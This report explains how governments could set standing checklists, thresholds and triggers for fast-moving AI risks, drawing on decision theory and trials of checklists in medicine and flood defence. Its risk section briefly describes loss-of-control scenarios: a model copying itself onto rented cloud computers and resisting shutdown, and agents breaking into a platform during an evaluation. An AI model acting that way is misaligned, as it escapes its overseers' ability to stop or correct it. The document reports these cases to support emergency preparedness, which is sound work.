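# Standing checklists and indicators for governments facing fast-moving AI risks

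## What a standing checklist is and why governments want one for AI

A standing checklist is a list of decisions that a government settles before an emergency and keeps up to date. Each decision has an owner, a legal basis and a deadline, so officials do not have to work out during a crisis who may act and how soon. Public health bodies and financial regulators have decades of experience with similar arrangements. More recently, researchers and a few governments have been trying to design one for artificial intelligence, where the risks can change faster than a legislature can pass a law.

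### Indicators, thresholds and triggers

An indicator is something that officials observe regularly because a change in it may signal rising risk. The height of a river is one example, and an AI model's score on a test of hacking skill could be another. A threshold is the value of an indicator, or the kind of event, at which something should happen. A trigger is a rule that starts a specified action when a threshold is crossed. People often confuse thresholds with triggers. A government that grades AI incidents from 1 to 5 has thresholds, but it has no trigger until it requires a named person to take a specified action when an incident is graded 4.

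Some thresholds are numbers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, where the thresholds include harm to more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients and an outage of more than 24 hours. Other thresholds are based on the type of event. For example, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The Bank of England requires firms to set a tolerance, the point at which disruption to a service becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues favour tolerances for ongoing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a large population, because the useful signal there is an abnormal change in the rate.

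A playbook is a longer document that sets out roles, questions and steps for one type of emergency, and it may contain checklists. Escalation means passing an incident to a higher level of authority, such as from an agency to the cabinet or from one country to others. A stand-down rule is a condition for ending an emergency measure, also set in advance. Without one, officials have to argue about when to end the measure while it is still in force.

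### One complete entry

A full checklist entry has eight parts. The table fills them in for an invented town with a gauge upstream on its river.

| Part | River example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The gauge reads 5.5 metres or more |
| Standard of evidence | Two readings ten minutes apart, both over the line |
| Decision | Evacuate the streets below the bridge |
| Owner | The county's duty emergency manager, or the deputy if the manager does not answer |
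| Legal power | The clause of the emergency law that lets the manager order people out |
| Deadline | 30 minutes from the second reading |
| People to inform | Residents, police, the hospital, the next town downstream |
| Stand-down rule | The gauge stays under 4.5 metres for 12 hours and an engineer has passed the flood bank as sound |

Suppose high water takes six hours to travel from the gauge to the town. Waiting for the second reading takes ten minutes, which leaves a lead time (the time between the trigger firing and the harm) of five hours and fifty minutes. The manager may take 30 minutes to give the order, and the evacuation takes four hours, so the town has 80 minutes to spare. A threshold of 5 metres would widen that margin but cause more false alarms, meaning evacuations for floods that never come, while one of 6 metres would cause more misses. Engineers can choose a threshold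 because they have records of many earlier floods.

The same parts are harder to fill in for AI. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The government would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need, such as the power to get access to computing providers or order a shutdown. They argue that a government can answer these questions today without knowing how likely the event is.

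*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would then have at most 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate containment and would have legal authority to gather information for an investigation. This definition of an incident is broad because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. However, it depends on the developer's own written claims, so a vague document would rarely trigger a report.

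### Reminders, forced decisions and audits

Checklists do different jobs, and evidence for one job does not carry over to another.

Some checklists remind experts of steps they already know but leave every decision to them. A surgical team, for example, confirms the patient's name and the site of the operation before the first cut, because skilled people forget simple things under pressure.

Other lists force a decision, as the river entry does. Stock exchanges have automated the idea with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices swing too far, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) recommends that frontier AI companies build an equivalent into their systems. If-then commitments follow the same design. In these, a company promises to take a specific protective measure if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability. Such lists guard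 against delay, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action altogether.

A third use is to audit readiness. The auditor takes a set of imagined emergencies, lists the capabilities the government would need in each, and checks whether it has them. Mengesha and colleagues give two national examples. The UK's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived its Target Capabilities List from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the list towards it. An audit can find a missing power or an untrained team months before an emergency, but it doesn't trigger a response when one begins.

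### Incident, emergency and crisis

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, separates AI incidents from AI emergencies and AI crises, a distinction that Gomez and colleagues credit to a 2025 explainer Nguyen wrote for it. In The Future Society's account of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, incidents are events that can escalate into emergencies or crises if nobody contains them, and crises are severe and society-wide. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes emergencies as threats that a government must detect and answer quickly. For the severe end of this scale, the nearest term at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, is "AI disaster". techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* describes this as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope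 with its own resources.

A coding agent deleting one firm's database is an incident. If the same fault starts spreading through hospital software overnight, it becomes an emergency. If hospitals, banks and power companies then fail together and the country cannot restore them without outside help, it becomes a crisis. A checklist needs to specify who decides when an event moves from one level to the next, because each move usually brings in a different official with different powers.

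Even the definition of the lowest level is disputed. The EU's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only once it has caused harm such as death, serious damage to health or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses, which caused little or no harm but could easily have caused a lot. The Future Society's experts said that narrow definitions miss early warnings, while broad ones overwhelm officials with unimportant reports. Governments that use an "incident" as a trigger have to choose how broadly to define it.

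### The risks that planners have in mind

Mengesha and colleagues build their scenarios around four classes of risk: AI-enabled cyberattack, biological misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Wasil and colleagues leave out concentration of power, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists large-scale manipulation instead.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people use a model to find flaws in software, write malicious code or run many intrusions at once. Gomez and colleagues describe one such attack, in which a group linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Wasil and colleagues also discuss the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once a foreign actor has a copy, the government has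 far fewer options. Governments already have playbooks for cyberattacks, so they can assign an AI entry to an existing owner and rely on existing powers.

Biological misuse means using a model to help make a weapon from a pathogen or toxin. Wasil and colleagues imagine users getting around the safeguards of a publicly released model. A trigger for this risk has to fire before anyone is ill. The developer may see the dangerous conversation without knowing what the user does next, and a health agency may see only the outbreak. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result.

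Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a class of emergency that needs its own response protocols. A limited form has already occurred, for example in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Wasil and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a company lets a new model carry out much of its AI research, progress speeds up tenfold, and the model becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. Some employees in this scenario are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call, a problem that a checklist could fix with little effort.

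Concentration of power is the risk that a small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. The group might be in a company, an army or the government itself, and in the last case the owner of the checklist is the source of the danger. The onset is also hard to date. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, lists growing concentration of wealth and power among several harms that make one another worse, which suggests a slow build-up with no single event that could serve as a trigger. Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty with one of their power scenarios. They rated none of the response capabilities as indispensable and wondered whether the scenario was a matter for emergency response at all.

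Their pilot also gives a first idea of where governments are least ready. Existing institutions could handle part of the response to cyber and biological scenarios without special preparation, but they were much weaker in scenarios involving loss of control or concentration of power. The team rated only 13 of 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. The pattern is still plausible, since health and cyber agencies have existed for decades and no agency has comparable experience with runaway software.

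### Why speed matters

AI abilities may not increase gradually the way a river rises. A developer trains a model over months but can release it in a day, so an indicator may be well below its threshold at one reading and far above it at the next. Mengesha and colleagues note that abilities can emerge abruptly and that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the time between important readings could shrink further.

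The government also cannot see much of the information. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that technical expertise in advanced AI is still concentrated in a handful of companies, and that voluntary sharing with the US government will probably not be enough as companies have more to lose from openness. Companies use their newest models internally before release, and The Future Society observes that dangerous behaviour often appears first at that stage, which outside documentation rules do not cover. Gomez and colleagues add that for most types of AI incident, the developer is almost alone in seeing the hazard early and has the least incentive to report it.

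Lawmaking is slow by comparison. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and the official version in September 2025. Even this guide, which didn't need a legislature's approval, took nine months to go from draft to official version. California, New York and the EU now have reporting laws, but The Future Society points out that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

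This is why some want governments to decide in advance how to respond. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) urges governments to establish crisis powers that have pre-defined trigger conditions and are subject to democratic accountability. China has gone furthest in formal planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The same article reports that Australia's government says it is preparing for any potential AI-related incident.

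The speed of AI development is also an argument against checklists. A list that names particular models, tests or companies goes out of date as they change, and The Future Society's experts warned that rapid advances can make response protocols obsolete before anyone uses them. Some of those experts objected to precaution in general, calling it burdensome, speculative and hard to defend politically. The case for a standing checklist therefore depends on whether a government can revise it about as fast as the technology changes, and whether its triggers respond to real developments.

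No government has yet used such a list in a society-wide AI crisis, so the evidence is indirect. Some comes from other fields, including trials of checklists and pre-set triggers, records of how often official triggers fired wrongly or failed to fire, and histories of governments that already had a plan when a crisis came. This evidence is based on real outcomes, but surgical operations and floods recur in familiar forms, and AI emergencies may not. Evidence about AI itself is more relevant, but there is less of it. Researchers can test models to see whether any measurement would work as an indicator, check how proposed triggers would have performed in past incidents, and watch officials talk through their decisions in simulated crises, known as tabletop exercises. Expert plans and adopted rules show what people think belongs on the list, but not whether the list works. Where experts cannot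 agree on the probabilities, or even on what might happen, the choice of a threshold depends on decision theory as much as on data.

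## The theory of setting triggers under uncertainty

Officials who wait until a danger is certain usually act too late, while those who respond to every hint waste money and use up the public's patience. Weather forecasters have a simple formula for choosing a point in between, but it requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for AI disasters. Planners therefore also borrow methods that can work without probabilities from fields such as flood defence.

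### When a warning is worth acting on

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the forecasters' formula, which is usually called the cost-loss rule. One of their examples is a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Evacuation costs C whether or not the storm comes. If the storm comes and nobody has left, the loss is L. When the probability of the storm is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so the governor should evacuate if p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

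p > C / L

If evacuating costs a tenth of the loss, the governor should do it at any probability above 10 percent. This rule assumes that evacuation prevents the whole loss. When a measure would prevent only part of the loss, L should stand for that part, so a shutdown order that stops half the harm needs twice the probability to be worthwhile as one that stops all of it at the same cost.

A government that follows this rule will have many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to a warning costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his warnings could then be false. A high share of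 false alarms does not by itself show that a trigger is badly set.

The rule also requires a number for the loss. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in L and accept that somebody has to put a value on it. On AI, people disagree about L and also about C, since they value the benefits of a delayed model differently. The rule still helps show what they disagree about. An official who would refuse to pause a model at a 10 percent risk of disaster must believe that the pause would do more than a tenth as much harm as the disaster.

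Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss. C / L is then zero, so the rule recommends any measure against any risk of extinction, however small. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on governing AI, accepts this argument in theory but doubts that it settles much in practice, because powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and its possible benefits could therefore be as large as its possible harms.

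### One warning or two

Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after a warning. Suppose 2 percent of new AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 160 of the 200 dangerous ones and 980 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged models, or 14 percent, are dangerous.

If the flagged models take a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it flags 128 of the 160 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous is therefore 128 in 226, or 57 percent. The table compares the probabilities after each test with the costs of two measures, one costing 5 percent of the loss it would avoid and the other 40 percent.

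| Evidence so far | Probability of danger | Take the 5% measure? | Take the 40% measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | No | No |
| One warning | 14% | Yes | No |
| Two independent warnings | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| One warning, then one clear result | 3.5% | No | No |

This is the argument for graduated triggers, which start with cheap measures and add expensive ones as the evidence builds. After one warning, a government might ask the developer to delay a release for a week and hand over its test records. It might wait for a second warning before ordering the developer to withdraw the model. The last row of the table could serve as a stand-down rule, since a clear result on the second test brings the risk back below 5 percent. Any measure that costs less than 2 percent of the loss it would avoid is worth taking before any warning, so it doesn't need a trigger.

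A single yes-or-no test can improve only some decisions. In this example, an all-clear on the first test lowers the risk to about 0.5 percent and a warning raises it to 14 percent. The test therefore doesn't change the decision on measures that cost less than 0.5 percent or more than 14 percent of the loss they would avoid. Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern in forecasts of European rain in the summer of 2014. For users whose measures were very cheap or very expensive, a single forecast was worse than knowing only how often it rains. A set of forecasts that gave probabilities was useful to a much wider range of users.

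The table also assumes that officials must decide at once. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss rule to an organiser who can cancel a Saturday event cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel. In the AI example, suppose officials have one warning and could take the 5 percent measure now or wait a week for the second test. If the measure will still cost 5 percent next week, waiting is better, because its expected cost is only 3.8 percent of the loss, even including the chance that the second test misses a real danger. Officials should act now if the measure's cost will rise above about 11 percent or if the harm could arrive within the week.

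Two warnings are a weaker reason to take the expensive measure when the indicators are correlated. If the second test always repeats the result of the first, the risk after two warnings is still 14 percent. If it repeats the first result half the time and is independent otherwise, the risk is 21 percent, far below the 40 percent threshold for the expensive measure. AI indicators are likely to be correlated, since two hacking tests may use similar tasks and a government may get both results from the same developer. A checklist that requires two warnings should therefore require them from different kinds of evidence, such as a laboratory test and a report of real misuse.

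False alarms do further harm if people stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people comply when the warning threshold is lower. In one version, about 40 percent of people comply if forecasters issue warnings at a probability of 1 percent, and almost 80 percent comply if forecasters wait for 30 percent. For a measure that costs 1 percent of the loss, the best threshold is then about 30 percent, and using it cuts expected costs by more than half. The saving shrinks to less than 5 percent when confident forecasts are rare and people have very little tolerance for false alarms. AI disasters probably resemble this second case. It may be better to choose early measures that don't depend on the public, such as a confidential call to the developer.

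### How much time a threshold buys

Some indicators grow exponentially, which means that they double at regular intervals. For these, the lead time depends on the number of doublings between the threshold and the level at which the danger begins:

lead time = doubling time × log2(danger level / threshold)

The number of doublings between the threshold and the danger level is the base-2 logarithm of the danger level divided by the threshold. A threshold set at a quarter of the danger level leaves two doublings. If the indicator doubles every seven months, which is within the range researchers have measured for some AI abilities, the government has 14 months to act after the indicator crosses the threshold, or seven months if growth is twice as fast.

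If officials take a reading every six months, they may notice almost six months late that the indicator has crossed the threshold, which leaves about eight months of that time in the slower case and one in the faster. The government also loses a full doubling time if the danger begins at half the level that experts estimated.

Planners can also start from the time they need and work out the threshold. Suppose a government needs 12 months to hire specialists and prepare an order. It must set the threshold at 30 percent of the danger level if the doubling time is seven months, or at 9 percent if it is three and a half months. Many more harmless models would set off the trigger at 9 percent, so faster progress means either less time to prepare or more false alarms.

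The formula also assumes steady growth. If AI systems speed up AI research so that the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the 14 months shrink to 10.5. A sudden jump may leave no lead time, so the government also needs measures it can take within hours.

Institutions have often been slow to accept exponential trends. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline. The industry instead grew by roughly 25 percent a year. At that rate it doubled about every three years, so the agency had far more time to correct its forecasts than a government would have with AI.

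### Why commit in advance

A government that has done all these calculations can still either commit to a response in advance or wait until the threshold is crossed to decide. Economists call this choice "rules versus discretion". In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can sometimes do better by binding itself. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the best policy. Builders expect this, so they build anyway. The government's promise is time-inconsistent, meaning that it has good reason to make the promise but will later have good reason to break it.

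A government might announce that it will halt any AI model that crosses a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, hoping that developers will build the safeguards early. But by the time a model crosses the threshold, hospitals and businesses may depend on it and investors may have billions at stake, which could make the government reluctant to halt it. If developers expect the government to give in, they have less reason to prepare. A law that requires the halt makes the threat more believable.

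Commitment also reduces delay. Six months of argument over who may act would use up almost half of a 14-month lead time. Political pressure is also likely to favour inaction, because a company knows exactly how much a halt would cost it, while the people the halt would save from a disaster will never know who they are. An official who can point to a published rule can better resist the company's lobbying.

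A fixed rule, however, may be wrong by the time it applies. Winter and Bullock's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill and probably many months. Developers can also exploit a fixed threshold by staying just below it.

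One compromise is to put the owner, the legal power and the deadline in a statute and let an agency revise the threshold. Winter and Bullock recommend this for the definition of a frontier model, although they acknowledge that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures. An earlier version of SB 1047 was more flexible, and they think a fixed cost threshold probably replaced it because small companies wanted assurance that the law would not cover them.

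Flexibility brings back some of the problem that commitment was supposed to solve, because an agency that can lower a threshold can also raise it in the week that a popular model crosses it. The law could require several months' notice before any increase takes effect. It could also make the action automatic unless a named minister cancels it and publishes the reasons. The minister would keep some discretion but could no longer block the action by doing nothing.

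### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 2 percent in the example above was invented. Suppose that one expert thinks 0.2 percent of new models are dangerous and another thinks 10 percent. After one warning from the same test, by Bayes' rule, the first expert's estimate rises to 1.6 percent and the second's to 47 percent. The first would reject even the measure with the 5 percent threshold, while the second would support the one with the 40 percent threshold. The test's accuracy is also hard to establish, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against. This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes.

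Waiting for experts to agree is a poor plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that their disagreement may last until events settle it, and recommends investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as technical expertise and the ability to test models. Several planning methods take a similar approach.

In assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that could fail and would ruin the plan if they did. For each one, they choose a signpost, an observation that would suggest the assumption is failing. They then look for ways to make failure less likely and to prepare for it. SB 1047 relied on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive to train. A suitable signpost would have been a cheap model that matched the leading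 ones, and its drafters could have prepared by adding a power to cover models based on their abilities.

Robust Decision Making, another RAND method, uses computers to test strategies against many possible futures. Analysts measure a strategy's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best available strategy for that future. They look for the conditions in which a promising strategy fails, revise it and test it again. They want a strategy that does acceptably well across most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The table illustrates this with invented costs.

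| Strategy | AI stays harmless | Danger grows slowly | Danger grows fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for visible harm | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare and act on triggers | 5 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Restrict AI now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Acting on triggers looks best here, but that depends on having enough lead time. If the danger grows so fast that the response comes too late, the government pays for its preparations and still suffers the whole loss. The cost in that column then rises from 45 to 105 and the largest regret from 5 to 65, which is worse than either alternative. An analyst would then try to shorten the response time or add a measure that works without warning.

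The method is seriously limited for AI because analysts need a model of how each action would change the outcome, and nobody has one that experts widely trust. The results also depend on which futures the analysts think to include. Mengesha and colleagues tried a simpler approach in their 2026 pilot, looking for response capabilities that a government would need whichever scenario it thinks most likely.

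Planners who use adaptive pathways map out several sequences of actions and decide which observations would make them switch from one to another. Britain's best-known example, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, protects London and the estuary from tidal floods. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan is based on a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency therefore didn't have to settle on one forecast before starting work.

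The original plan named ten indicators. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check indicators every five years, including the number of homes and the condition of the flood defences. They also follow sea level projections, and they update the whole plan every ten years. The readings inform decisions that already have deadlines, but none of them automatically starts construction. The agency sets the deadlines by working back from when London will need each defence.

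The first full update moved several of those deadlines. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the upgrade of defences upstream of the Thames Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future moved from 2050 to 2040 to allow time for planning and approval before construction. The chosen option had to be working by 2070. The agency had originally favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but it kept all the options open after a review found that the alternatives had become closer in value.

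The dates may be moving again. In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). According to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), the Financial Times reported later that month that Britain would have to build a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned because of climate change.

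AI planners could work back from the date when a measure will be needed in the same way, but they would have to do so on a much shorter cycle, because an indicator that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years. They may also discover that their indicators measure the wrong thing.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, apply similar reasoning to legislation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

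- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Its abilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

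The last assumption separates Winter and Bullock from people who simply want to wait. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) draws on finance theory to argue that governments often do better to see where problems arise before they pass rules for a new technology. Winter and Bullock also see value in waiting, but a government can benefit from the delay only if it can act afterwards.

Most of their proposals would give governments information or skilled staff. One would require developers to submit reports. The US government proposed such a rule under President Biden and later abandoned it. The authors estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. California's current AI law protects only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic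 risks. Other proposals include government testing of models, better security against theft and a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Many of these proposals would supply the readings that triggers depend on.

The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that a programme with only a 5 percent chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify its cost many times over. This is the cost-loss rule with a very small C / L. The argument is persuasive for cheap measures such as reporting, but it would justify almost any programme with a small chance of success, so it gives little help in choosing between programmes that compete for the same few experts.

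Supporters of stricter regulation object that this strategy delays rules that are already needed. Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology and that their mistakes are hard to undo. They cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast discussion of the essay (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they add that Europe's precautionary approach risks creating rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. They also consider a ban on frontier development politically unrealistic in the near future. Bullock (2026) accepts that people confident in strict rules will find the strategy insufficient, but argues they should still prefer it to the status quo.

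These replies are stronger against detailed rules than against triggers. The authors count only 27 bills that the US Congress passed into law in 2023, so a law it starts writing once the danger is obvious could easily come too late. They do recommend if-then rules, which a legislature can pass before the danger appears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and this applies to the whole strategy.

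Critics on the other side fear that a government with new tools for regulating AI may use them too soon, or use them to punish opponents and entrench itself. Winter and Bullock answer that gathering information and hiring experts give officials little power to coerce anyone, and that elected bodies should supervise the agencies. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

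They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. Their example is the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They admit that officials might need to take the same kinds of action quickly in a real emergency. This leaves a gap in a standing checklist, because officials cannot force a developer to follow an entry without the legal power to do so. A legislature could fill part of the gap with narrow powers that become available only after a specified trigger, expire after a few weeks and require its approval for any extension.

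## Trials of checklists and pre-set triggers in other fields

The case for deciding in advance depends on whether a prepared list changes what people do under pressure. Researchers have tested this mostly in hospitals, where emergencies are common enough to study and experts largely agree on the right response. The best evidence on pre-set triggers comes from an aid programme that sent people cash before a flood.

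### Crisis checklists in simulated emergencies

Pilots use a checklist when an engine fails. Surgical teams usually work from memory when a patient's heart stops, according to Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013) tested whether surgical teams would do better with checklists. In the trial, 17 teams from three medical centres went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises.

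The teams missed 6 percent of critical steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them. After adjusting for the hospital, the type of crisis, learning and fatigue, the researchers estimated that checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 58 to 82 percent). Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked both with and without them, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. However, the trial involved no real patients, so the researchers could count completed steps but could not measure survival.

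Checklists also helped in smaller simulations. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one in which intensive-care staff completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without, and another in which omissions on a surgical ward fell from 33 to 10 percent. The benefit may be smaller when staff already know what matters most. In *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia*, 15 pairs of trainee doctors treated a simulated case of a rare, dangerous reaction to anaesthetics. Pairs with a poster or an app scored higher, but those without one also remembered all the essential steps.

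*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary primary-care workplaces, where checklists made no significant difference. Staff started chest compressions promptly, but many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly 76 percent of the time. A checklist can remind staff to use an injector without teaching them how to use it. The paper also notes that earlier trials tested volunteers in simulated environments, who may behave differently from staff at their own workplace.

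Checklists can also do harm. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* lists problems researchers have found with emergency aids, including distraction, extra work and fixation on one explanation. Some staff avoid the aids because they fear looking unprofessional, and others pick the wrong one. Picking the wrong aid is an especially worrying problem for AI, because officials may not know at first whether they are dealing with a hacker, a software fault or a model acting outside human control.

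### Routine checklists in surgery

Most hospital checklists are for ordinary operations. The best known is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical list, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the list at eight hospitals in eight countries. Many health systems adopted it after the study appeared. The province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals there before and after they introduced one.

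| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, while the changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. The checklist may have saved some lives there, but an effect as large as in the eight hospitals is very unlikely.

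Neither study had a control group, so other changes could have affected the results. At one of the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, staff were already completing all six tracked safety steps for 94 percent of patients. That share didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, which is a reason for caution about the larger effect. Better teamwork or chance might explain the drop, or staff may have tried harder because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues could not rule out this last explanation, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

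### Michigan's infection programme and England's copy

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a Michigan programme to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. The programme promoted five practices, such as washing hands and removing lines that patients no longer need. In the 103 intensive-care units that reported data, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months.

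The checklist was one part of a larger programme, although it often gets the credit. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, kept the necessary supplies on a cart, and received regular figures on its infections. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, a skin disinfectant. They didn't test the parts separately. They also didn't randomise the units, because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no data from before the programme.

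England then tried to reproduce the result in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, through the Matching Michigan programme. The infection rate in adult units fell to 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But the units joined in four groups at different times, so those in the programme could be compared with those still waiting, which Michigan's design had not allowed. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) that infections fell just as fast in the waiting units, and among patients infected outside intensive care, whom the programme didn't target. Much of the improvement would probably have happened without the programme.

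### Why the results differ

England's units had less to learn from the programme because the health department had been promoting almost the same practices since 2007, whereas Michigan's list was new to the units that received it. Michigan's improvement could also have been part of a wider trend, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the trend. The programme therefore probably works best where staff know about good practices but don't yet follow them consistently.

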